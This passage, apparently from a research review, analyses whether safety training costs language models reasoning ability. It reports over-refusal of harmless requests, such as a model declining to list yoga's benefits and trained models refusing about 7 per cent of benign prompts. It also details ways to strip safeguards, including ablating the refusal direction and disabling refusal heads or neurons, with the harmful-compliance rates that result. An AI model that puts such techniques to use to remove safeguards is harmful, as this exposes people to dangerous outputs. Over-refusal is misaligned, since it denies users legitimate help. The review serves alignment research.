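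All these runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Under LoRA, even DirectRefusal never lowered reasoning scores by more than five points, so the data explain only part of ThinkSafe's results. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated ThinkSafe with all weights trainable, which lowered reasoning scores by an average of 3.5 points across five models.

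### Which tokens the training changes

Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to training by imitation. ThinkSafe's examples are in the model's own words, but training still pushes the model to reproduce each one token by token.

At every position, the network computes a score for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities $p_S$. When the training text is fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is $p_S - e_y$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all others. Suppose that in the middle of a refusal the model gives "the" a probability of 0.7 and "a" a probability of 0.3, and either word would fit. If the example has "a", the gradient for "the" and "a" is $(0.7, -0.7)$, which pushes the model strongly towards "a" for reasons unrelated to safety. The loss adds up these terms over the whole response, so it includes hundreds of irrelevant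 pushes along with a few useful ones.

If the model wrote the examples, the gradients from irrelevant word choices cancel on average, because "the" appears in 70 per cent of the examples and "a" in 30, matching the model's own probabilities. The cancellation is imperfect when the dataset is small and the model sees it several times. If another author wrote the examples and uses "a" nine times out of ten, the average gradient for ("the", "a") is $(0.7, 0.3) - (0.1, 0.9) = (0.6, -0.6)$, and the model steadily drifts towards that author's style.

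On-policy self-distillation, which Fu and colleagues adapted to safety under the name OPSA, replaces the fixed example. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response without any special instruction. A frozen copy, the teacher, reads the same response with an instruction to refuse in front of it, and computes its own probabilities $p_T$ for each next token. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two. In the direction from teacher to student, the gradient with respect to the scores is

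$$p_S - p_T.$$

The gradient is zero where the instruction makes no difference to the next token, as with "the" and "a". At the start of an answer to a harmful request, the student might give "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The gradient is then $(0.85, -0.85)$, so nearly all of the training affects the choice between complying and refusing.

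Earlier evidence suggested that this choice depends on very few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their untrained counterparts and found that they differed mostly in the first few output tokens. Making an untrained model more likely to open with a refusal brought its safety close to that of a trained one. They called this *shallow safety alignment* and considered it a weakness, since a model that doesn't refuse at the start is unlikely to refuse later. The finding is encouraging for reasoning, because a small change to the model seems to be enough to produce refusals. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern on 500 harmful prompts, where the teacher and the untrained student differed most in the first ten tokens and much less after about thirty.

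This measurement is of KL divergence, not gradients, so their claim that imitation spreads gradient across the response goes beyond it. OPSA also trains directly on the divergence between teacher and student, so the divergence should be smaller afterwards. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, show that imitation can also concentrate gradients on early tokens. Once a refusal has begun, an untrained model can already predict much of what follows. If it gives each later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at those tokens is at most a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. In their measurements on two Llama models, however, later tokens had probabilities of only about 0.5, so the gradients would shrink but not vanish.

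How much they shrink depends on how predictable the text is to the model, which perplexity measures. The size of the gradient on the logit of the example's own token is one minus that token's probability. For Qwen3-1.7B, this is about 0.35 for a typical token in its own writing and 0.86 for one in STAR-1. The mismatch and spread-out-gradient explanations are therefore largely the same.

The average reasoning score across five models was 68.3 per cent before training, 63.8 after SafeChain and 67.9 after OPSA. OPSA's loss was therefore 90 per cent smaller than SafeChain's, but the average overstates how well OPSA preserved mathematics. On MATH500 the scores were 87.6 before training, 81.7 after SafeChain and 84.0 after OPSA, a loss only 38 per cent smaller than SafeChain's. Improvements on HumanEval, a coding test, offset much of the remaining loss in the average.

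Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, examined which tokens carry the teacher's signal. About 8 per cent of tokens carried 80 per cent of the divergence, but 71 per cent of those tokens were irrelevant to safety, because the instruction to refuse also changes the teacher's style. They therefore trained only on the roughly 2 per cent of tokens that mark a turn towards refusal, a safety check or a mention of risk. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average fell from 62.8 to 61.7 per cent, and the model resisted 91.2 per cent of harmful prompts. With supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1, its reasoning average was 57.3 per cent and it resisted 88.3 per cent of harmful prompts. In one run, they kept only the tokens where the teacher begins to check the request, which averaged fewer than one per response. Safety rose from 54.4 to 89.3 per cent, and the average for mathematics and code fell by 0.2 points.

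A refusal method can change more than the opening words of a response and still spare reasoning, as long as the changes don't reach ordinary tasks. *SAVeR$^2$* reports a model that diverges from its starting point throughout its responses to safety prompts but hardly at all on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the change from the opening words to a later stage, where the model assesses the request and decides.

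### Eight tokens

In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained models to begin their chain of thought on harmful prompts with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first", and did not train them on anything after it. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this avoided 92 per cent of the reasoning loss that DirectRefusal caused. The share of harmful answers on one test fell from 49.2 to 10.4 per cent, compared with 26.0 per cent for DirectRefusal. An 8-billion-parameter Llama version avoided 72 per cent of the loss, but half of its training data were mathematics problems, so it is a less clean test.

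The loss depended heavily on the choice of phrase. On the Llama version, MATH500 accuracy was 90.4 per cent before training and 84.0 after training with the original phrase. When Jeung and colleagues used "I think it's a harmful request" instead, accuracy fell to 47.6. The model had begun to apply the phrase to mathematics, and in one example it refused a currency conversion. Confining training to a handful of tokens therefore does not prevent the loss if those tokens teach the model to stop.

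Skipping the chain of thought can lower a model's reasoning scores by as much as many reported safety taxes, even when its weights don't change. Jeung and colleagues took a 32-billion-parameter model without further training and closed its chain of thought as soon as it opened. Its average reasoning score fell from 74.9 to 55.2 per cent. When they instead inserted the safety phrase and let the model continue reasoning, it scored 74.1 per cent and its rate of harmful answers fell by more than half.

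Lee and colleagues did not reproduce SAFEPATH's safety results when they repeated the method with LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter model. Their model still gave harmful answers to 51.4 per cent of the StrongReject prompts, whereas Jeung and colleagues had reported none. The LoRA version seems to have learned very little, so its good reasoning scores are not evidence that a model can be made safe with little loss of reasoning.

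### Reinforcement learning on the same prompts

Reinforcement learning also uses responses that the model writes itself. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1's prompts. The safety test AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses risky requests.

| Model and training | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
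| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.26 | 49.24 | 92.00 | 46.30 | 30.52 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 47.54 | 91.80 | 46.88 | 31.87 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 49.68 | 92.30 | 49.53 | 32.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 59.53 | 96.40 | 74.22 | 40.57 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 0.51 | 59.79 | 95.50 | 74.69 | 42.55 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 58.33 | 96.40 | 75.16 | 44.11 |

After reinforcement learning, the DeepSeek model was safer and did slightly better on every reasoning benchmark. Qwen3-8B did as well or better on all of them except GPQA. A gain in safety therefore does not always require a loss in reasoning, or the reverse.

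The table is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning over imitation, because supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 did not lower either model's average. The choice of dataset mattered more. Supervised fine-tuning on R2D-R1, another safety dataset, lowered Qwen3-8B's average by nearly eight points and improved its safety less than STAR-1 did. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always cause the smaller loss. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B lost 2.8 points after reinforcement learning and 2.0 after supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1.

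### Whether safety was equal

If a method preserved more reasoning by teaching less refusal, it wouldn't show whether the training data explain the loss. The table below compares each method with its baseline, the dataset or recipe it was meant to improve on. "Before" is the reasoning average before safety training. Each pair of figures gives the baseline first and the new method second. Higher safety scores are better, but the studies used different tests, so safety scores can be compared only within a row.

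| Method and model | Compared with | Before | Reasoning after | Tax removed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 / 48.7 | 77% | 99.5 / 96.3 |
| Rewriting, s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 / 42.3 | 58% | 98.4 / 98.4 |
| Rewriting, s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 / 60.1 | 61% | 97.0 / 93.9 |
| ThinkSafe, seven models (LoRA) | SafeChain | 64.4 | 62.9 / 65.5 | all | 62.6 / 79.0 |
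| OPSA, five models | SafeChain | 68.3 | 63.8 / 67.9 | 90% | 74.5 / 89.7 |
| SAFEPATH, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DirectRefusal | 60.8 | 50.2 / 60.0 | 92% | 71.0 / 88.5 |

Rewriting DirectRefusal lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's safety score on jailbreak prompts from 91.6 to 82.0 per cent. In the R1-ACT comparison, which is properly matched, rewriting recovered 21 points of the reasoning loss without reducing safety, but 15 points remained. ThinkSafe, OPSA and SAFEPATH were all safer than the methods they replaced, so weaker refusal training can't explain their better reasoning. However, OPSA's models refused about 7 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with less than 2 per cent for SafeChain's.

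These results make a fixed capacity conflict unlikely, at least at the levels of safety the benchmarks measure. In the clearest counterexample, Xie and colleagues trained a version of s1.1-7B on rewritten DirectRefusal examples, using a form of LoRA. It scored 98.7 per cent on safety and 59.2 on reasoning, slightly above where it started, so a network of that size has enough capacity for both. Very small models might still have too little. In Fu and colleagues' tests, training on SafeChain lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score by 12.7 points and Qwen3-1.7B's by 5.1, but did not lower Qwen3-8B's. That pattern is consistent with a capacity limit, but the larger of the DeepSeek models lost more than the smaller one.

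Refusal and reasoning may share weights even if the model has enough capacity for both. Training on another model's text can only make a model worse at mathematics by changing something that mathematics depends on, so the mismatch account also assumes some sharing. It leaves open whether reasoning shares those weights with refusal in particular or with writing in general. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on four datasets of equal size: refusals and harmless answers, each in the model's own words and in another model's. If the other model's harmless answers reduced mathematical performance as much as its refusals did, refusal would have no special part in the loss. If refusals did more damage than harmless answers in both styles, even after excluding problems the model declined to answer, something about refusal itself would be interfering with reasoning.

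## Switching off neurons and attention heads

Ablation experiments can test whether refusal and reasoning use the same parts of a network, without further training. Researchers score each unit, such as a neuron or an attention head, by how much it matters to one skill. They set the outputs of the highest-scoring units to zero while the model runs, then measure both skills.

Random units serve as the control, because disabling any large group of units makes a model somewhat worse at everything. If disabling refusal units lowers the mathematics score by 18 points and disabling random units lowers it by 7, only the difference of 11 points is evidence of sharing. Even 11 points is too high if the random units contribute less to the network's output than the refusal units do.

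Yan and colleagues did the most detailed work of this kind. They studied reasoning-induced misalignment when a model writes a chain of thought and after it trains on mathematics.

### Harmful answers with and without a chain of thought

Yan and colleagues gave four Qwen3 models 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test, with chain of thought on or off. GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The mathematics problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. All figures are percentages.

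| Model | Harmful answers, off | Harmful answers, on | Mathematics, off | Mathematics, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 22.9 | 8.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8 | 15.7 | 15.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 | 23.1 | 11.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 14.1 | 41.7 | 42.1 |

The rate also rose for all four models on two other sets of harmful requests. For example, with the chain of thought off, Qwen3-4B refused to give a risky GameStop trading strategy that ignored all dangers. With it on, the model started working out what the user wanted and how to provide it.

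In the last row of the table, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave almost twice as many harmful answers with the chain of thought on, but its mathematics score barely changed. This result does not fit a simple trade-off between refusal and reasoning, since writing a chain of thought can apparently weaken refusal without improving reasoning.

The fine-tuning results varied across models. In the copying control, each question asked for something already stated in the problem, such as what Natalia sold to her friends instead of how many she sold. Training on copying had almost no effect on the average rate of harmful answers, but it lowered the rate for six models and raised it by 7.2 points for Mistral-7B and 13.3 points for Mixtral-8x7B. For those two models, copying alone accounted for most of the rise that followed mathematics training.

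Comparing each model with itself gives better evidence than comparing averages. All eight models gave more harmful answers after training on mathematics than after training on copying, by between 3.3 and 10.9 points. Part of that gap may come from the amount of training, since the copied answers were single short sentences and the worked solutions were longer.

### Attention heads and the moment of refusal

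With the chain of thought off, a Qwen3 prompt contains an empty thinking block just before the answer. Yan and colleagues looked for attention heads in Qwen3-4B that focus on this empty block as the model starts to answer a harmful request, but on an earlier token when the chain of thought is on. They call these *refusal heads* and found most of the influential ones in the lower layers. Disabling them weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than disabling the same number of random heads in each layer.

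That signal is a score computed from activations, not a count of refusals. The experiment identifies heads that support refusal, but it did not measure mathematical performance, so it does not show that reasoning also needs them. Training on GSM8K hardly changed where the heads attended but cut the refusal score at the empty block by 44 per cent, so most of the damage from training probably comes from other changes.

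In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In reasoning models with poor safety, the estimate stayed high for most of the chain of thought and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens. Safer reasoning models showed little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that push the model away from refusing. Disabling about 3 per cent of heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10 per cent, from roughly 30 per cent on one test. They warn that other parts of a network can compensate for a disabled head, and that disabling many heads can make the output collapse. They did not report reasoning scores for the models with disabled heads.

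The two studies seem to disagree about the middle of the chain of thought. Yan and colleagues found that activations there did not distinguish requests Qwen3-4B would refuse from those it would answer, whereas Yin and colleagues found a strong refusal signal. This may be because they trained their classifiers on different kinds of examples. Yin and colleagues took refusals from harmful requests and other answers from ordinary chat, so their classifier may partly detect harmfulness. Yan and colleagues compared refused and answered requests that were all harmful. They also found that harmful and harmless requests stayed easy to tell apart throughout.

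On either reading, the model still represents the danger while it reasons, which weakens the idea that reasoning training overwrites what a model needs to refuse. A few attention heads that carry the wrong information into the answer could cause the failure even if the network had ample capacity for both skills.

### Disabling the neurons that refusal depends on

To find refusal neurons, Yan and colleagues added a stated criminal purpose, such as money laundering, to each harmful request. This made refusal much more likely, cutting Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers from 22.9 to 5 per cent. They recorded every MLP neuron's highest activation over the request and the response, both with and without the stated purpose. For each pair of requests, they listed the neurons whose peak rose most when the purpose was stated, then kept only the neurons listed for every pair.

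Setting those neurons to zero raised the harmful-answer rate by 13.26 points on average, while disabling the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19. Mathematics accuracy fell by 18.19 points, compared with 7.32 for random neurons. This is the most direct evidence that refusal and mathematical reasoning share neurons.

The control may be too weak, however. A neuron whose peak activation rises on every pair is probably active on many kinds of text, while many random neurons barely activate. If the neurons' output vectors are equally long, zeroing an activation of 2 removes ten times as much from the residual stream as zeroing one of 0.2. Random neurons with the same typical activation would make a better comparison. Testing a third skill, such as translation, would also help. If translation performance fell as far as mathematics performance, the neurons would be important for language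 processing in general.

### A score for entanglement

Yan and colleagues also tried to measure competition during training. Their *reciprocal activation shift* compares a group of $n$ neurons before and after fine-tuning on mathematics. Let $a_j$ and $a'_j$ be neuron $j$'s activation on harmful requests before and after training, and let $b_j$ and $b'_j$ be its activations on mathematics problems. The score combines the activation lost on harmful requests with the activation gained on mathematics:

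$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j:\,a_j > a'_j}\left|\frac{a_j - a'_j}{a'_j}\,a_j\right|, \qquad \delta_{\text{math}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j:\,b'_j > b_j}\left|\frac{b'_j - b_j}{b_j}\,b'_j\right|,$$

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}} + \delta_{\text{math}}}.$$

The last formula is a harmonic mean, which is large only when both quantities are large. In all four models tested, the score was higher after training on solutions with lazy reasoning habits than after training on cleaned ones.

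The score detects two changes in a group of neurons, so it can be high even if no single neuron changed in both ways. If one neuron in a group of two falls from 2 to 1 on harmful requests and rises from 1 to 2 on mathematics, while the other stays the same, both $\delta$ values are 1 and so is the score. The score is also 1 if the first neuron only falls on harmful requests and the second only rises on mathematics, by the same amounts. Yan and colleagues infer competition within individual neurons, which is a stronger claim than the score supports.

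To test whether the score tracks lost safety, they saved eight checkpoints while training on GSM8K and correlated several measures with the change in the rate of harmful answers.

| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement score, refusal neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Entanglement score, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
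| Activation gained on mathematics only | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |

The entanglement score has the best average correlation, but the headline figure of 0.89 is for Qwen3-4B alone. With eight points, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the correlations for two of the other models are borderline and the one for Phi3.5-Mini is not significant. Checkpoints from one run are also not independent, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

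The safety half of the formula also adds little. In two of the four models, the activation gain on mathematics alone tracks lost safety better than the full score does. When Yan and colleagues trained on logic puzzles instead, the full score averaged 0.58 and the activation gain on the puzzles averaged 0.56. Most of these numbers would fit a simpler explanation, that the more a model changes during reasoning training, the less safe it becomes.

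### Disabling reasoning instead

Li and colleagues did the reverse, removing weights that reasoning depends on and measuring safety. They scored each weight by its absolute size multiplied by the size of the inputs it receives. They then deleted the weights that ranked in the top 40 per cent for worked reasoning problems but not in the top 30 per cent for safety data.

Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, became clearly safer. Deleting a random 20 per cent of weights made no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training leaves the original safety mechanisms in place but masks them with overactive reasoning.

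The experiment shows only that some of the weights used for reasoning are not needed for safe behaviour and may work against it. It cannot measure how much the two skills share, because the procedure does not prune the weights that matter most for safety. Li and colleagues also chose the two percentages based on how safe the pruned model was, and did not report its mathematics score.

They then used the pruned models as teachers, fine-tuning each original model to imitate its pruned version's activations on harmful requests while keeping its own activations on reasoning problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers fell from 45 to 1 per cent, and its MATH-500 score fell from 83 to 81. A 14-billion-parameter model's harmful answers fell from 23 to 0 per cent, and its MATH-500 score from 85 to 84. The teacher was also given a reminder not to produce harmful content, so the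 improvement in safety cannot all be attributed to pruning. Still, if reasoning does mask safety in these models, their mathematical ability does not depend on that masking. The same method worked on a medical model, so the effect may not be specific to reasoning.

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the output of each attention head in ordinary chat models to tell correct from incorrect answers to commonsense questions. They then disabled the 10 per cent of heads with the most accurate classifiers in the first 11 layers. Reasoning accuracy fell from 41.4 to 23.8 per cent for Llama-2-7B, from 48.7 to 33.4 for Llama-2-13B and from 51.3 to 32.8 for Llama-3.2-3B. The share of safe responses to harmful requests changed by at most 1.2 points. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal is a shallow habit that does not rely on reasoning.

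Those heads may have no special connection to reasoning. In the first 11 layers, the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. With 300 test examples, luck alone would put the top tenth of guessing classifiers at about 54 per cent or higher. The procedure may therefore have picked early heads nearly at random, and without a control that switches off randomly chosen heads, we cannot tell whether the damage was specific. The safety test was also easy. Its requests were direct, and the intact models already gave safe responses to at least 97 per cent of them.

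A more recent experiment has a better control. In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied why models sometimes recognise danger in their chain of thought and then give a harmful answer in another language. They looked for units that matter more to the answer when a chain of thought precedes it than when none does. Each unit is a single row or column of an attention layer's weight matrices, much smaller than a head. Disabling these units raised Gemma4-12B's rate of harmful answers on a multilingual test from 7.9 to 51.8 per cent, while disabling equally many random units in the same layers raised it only to 9.4. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 15.5 to 31.1 per cent with the chosen units disabled and to 15.9 with random ones disabled.

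Gemma4-12B's mathematics score stayed close to normal when Zhang and colleagues switched off units selected from the top 3 per cent or fewer. At 5 per cent it fell to 83.6, from 91.8 for the intact model. So safety depends on a small set of units much more than mathematics does, while a larger set includes units that both depend on. The units also appear to help the model use its reasoning to refuse, so part of what the two skills share is helpful.

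### How the results could all be true

| Study | Disabled units | Effect on safety | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | MLP neurons linked to refusal | Harmful answers up 13.3 points | Down 18.2 points |
| Li and colleagues | Weights linked to reasoning but not safety | Clearly fewer harmful answers | Not reported |
| Hu and colleagues | Early heads linked to reasoning | Almost none | Down 15 to 19 points |
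| Zhang and colleagues | Attention units linked to using the chain of thought | Harmful answers up 16 to 44 points | Little at 3 per cent (Gemma4-12B) |

If refusal used only some of the units that mathematics uses, that would explain much of the table. Suppose mathematics uses units 1 to 100 and refusal uses only units 1 to 10. Disabling the refusal units would then damage both skills, as Yan and colleagues found. Disabling units 50 to 60 would damage only mathematics, as Hu and colleagues found. The units could overlap in this way without mathematics and refusal interfering with each other.

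The shared units might also help the model work out what the user is asking, which it must do before it can refuse a request or solve a problem. Neurons that respond strongly when a request states its purpose could belong to this step. Without them, a model would miss a criminal purpose and misread a mathematics problem, so both scores would fall even though refusal and reasoning did not compete.

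The answer also depends on how a study ranks units. Yan and colleagues looked for large activations, Li and colleagues for large weights with large inputs, Hu and colleagues for heads that carry readable information, and Zhang and colleagues for units whose removal changes the model's final representation. A head can carry readable information that the rest of the network does not use. A study that selects many units will also find a lot of overlap between any two skills. If the units for each skill were selected independently, the top 3 per cent for two skills would share 3 per cent of their members on average, and the top 40 per cent would share 40 per cent.

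Damage to the model may account for some of the apparent gains or stability in safety. A model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph cannot give useful instructions for a crime, and a grader that looks for harmful content will count its output as safe. After ablation, Llama-2-7B scored only slightly better than guessing (20 per cent) on five-option questions, so its safe responses may not all have been refusals. Li and colleagues' pruned models also need to be checked for incoherent output. Incoherence can't explain the results of Yan and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues, though, because their damaged models became more harmful.

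No study in the table disabled refusal units and reasoning units in the same model while using equally active random units as a control and counting refusals, incoherent answers and correct solutions separately. Until one does, the results support partial sharing, mostly of a kind that need not make the two skills compete, rather than a single pool of neurons that refusal and reasoning must divide.

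### Whether neurons are the right unit

All of this assumes that a single neuron is a meaningful unit to switch off. The standard objection is superposition, which can undermine explanations of single neurons, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) warn in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives evidence that representations in AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, are spread across many neurons. If a language model works the same way, disabling a "refusal neuron" also removes parts of unrelated concepts, which can unintentionally worsen the model's performance in mathematics.

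Recent work on language models gives more support to studying individual neurons. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) likewise reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

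If these findings hold for the models in the ablation studies, it is harder to dismiss the overlap that Yan and colleagues found as a side effect of neurons that mix unrelated functions. But Cammarata's condition about signs matters, because a neuron could help with refusal when its activation is positive and with algebra when it is negative. Setting that neuron to zero would damage both skills, so the experiment would count it as shared even though the two uses never occur at the same moment. Zeroing only the positive activations, and then only the negative ones, would reveal such cases.

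Even if the neurons are clean, ranking them by their highest activations may not identify the ones that matter. Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* shows that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its causal effect, and that its lower activations often come from very different inputs. Yan and colleagues ranked neurons by their highest activations, so their refusal neurons may have most of their effect at ordinary activation levels, on text unrelated to refusal.

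The case for neurons also applies only to MLP layers. Hu and colleagues disabled whole attention heads, and Zhang and colleagues disabled rows and columns of attention matrices. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considers MLPs already fairly sparse and tractable but expects attention to need a different tool, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. A head that carries the subject of a request to the end of the prompt might contribute to refusal on one input and algebra on another, and zeroing it would remove its contribution to both.

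## Removing the refusal direction and measuring reasoning

Directional ablation is more selective than switching off neurons, because it removes only one direction from the residual stream. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the refusal direction, each activation $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

Researchers remove the refusal direction at every layer and every token while the model runs. Reasoning scores should stay about the same if refusal and reasoning use separate directions. If the scores fall, the two skills may share the direction, or the estimated direction may contain something besides refusal.

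### Thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues ran this test on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and ablating the direction largely stopped these refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

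The table shows percentage scores for six of the 13 models before and after ablation, and the average change across all 13. ARC consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common false beliefs.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 51.7 → 52.0 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
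| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Average change, 13 models | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, more than half of the total loss in mathematics across the 13 models. The other 12 lost 0.3 points on average. For these models and tests, refusal and general ability seem to depend on largely separate directions.

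The exception is TruthfulQA, where all 13 models scored lower after ablation. When a question assumed that the government was hiding alien spaceships, the intact Llama-3 8B corrected the assumption, while the ablated version speculated about the government's motives. The refusal direction may therefore also help a model correct false premises.

The small losses on the other tests are partly due to how Arditi and colleagues chose the directions. They rejected any candidate whose removal changed the model's predictions for harmless instructions by more than a set amount. This screen covered only the first token of each answer, so it could not guarantee good mathematics scores. It also predicted those scores poorly, since Llama-2 13B's direction came closest to the limit but the model lost only 0.3 points on GSM8K. The experiment is best read as showing that each model has at least one direction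 that refusal depends on and that the model hardly uses on these benchmarks.

Even in chat models, refusal does not depend entirely on this direction. Llama-2 7B has a default system prompt that tells it to avoid harmful content. After ablation, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9 per cent of one set of requests without this prompt and to 22.6 per cent with it. The same instruction made almost no difference to ablated Qwen models. So in some models, text can restore refusal after the direction is removed, which may matter for reasoning models because they write a lot of text before they answer.

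### Four reasoning models

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) repeated the test on four reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Three had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning and was also trained to consult safety policies in its chain of thought. For each model, the researchers computed one refusal direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the whole chain of thought.

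The refusal columns below give the percentage of 487 held-out requests that the model refused. The last two columns give the average compliance score, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a detailed harmful answer, on 24 requests that all four models refused before ablation.

| Model | Refused before | Refused, prompt direction removed | Refused, chain-of-thought direction removed | Compliance, prompt direction removed | Compliance, chain-of-thought direction removed |
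|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation is less reliable here than in chat models. The 24 hard requests support this better than the full set of 487, where ablation eliminated most refusals. GPT-OSS-20B's low compliance score also has a different cause. With its prompt direction ablated, the model failed to finish 40 per cent of its responses, up from 2.4 per cent, and sometimes looped or produced gibberish. Unfinished responses counted as zero, so the finished ones must have averaged about 0.94. Ablation removed refusal in this model but also damaged its ability to write a chain of thought.

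The researchers then removed the chain-of-thought direction and tested reasoning on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and BBEH Mini, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. Scores fell in ten of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 per cent of the original score, whereas the chat models had lost about 2 per cent on GSM8K. Yamaguchi and colleagues infer that refusal and general ability are partly entangled in reasoning models.

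The experiment had no random-direction control, so it cannot show how much of the loss is specific to refusal. Its method of choosing a direction also did less to protect ability than the chat-model study's method. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the layer that produced the most compliance with harmful requests while keeping responses coherent, and did not screen out directions that changed harmless answers. That difference could explain some of the extra damage.

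Harder benchmarks could account for more of the difference between the two studies' results. Suppose ablation gives each step of a solution an extra 0.3 per cent chance of a fatal mistake. The chance of solving a five-step school problem then falls by 1.5 per cent, and the chance of solving a hundred-step competition problem falls by 26 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real models catch some of their mistakes, but the same small disturbance could produce both studies' results. Testing chat models and reasoning models on the same problems would show whether it does.

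### Refusals decided in the chain of thought

Whether a chat model refuses is settled by the time it writes its first word. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether refusal is settled before that chain begins. For each of 2,446 requests, they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each. They compared the standard deviation of all 25 compliance scores with the average standard deviation among answers that shared a chain of thought. The two should be similar if refusal is settled before the chain of thought.

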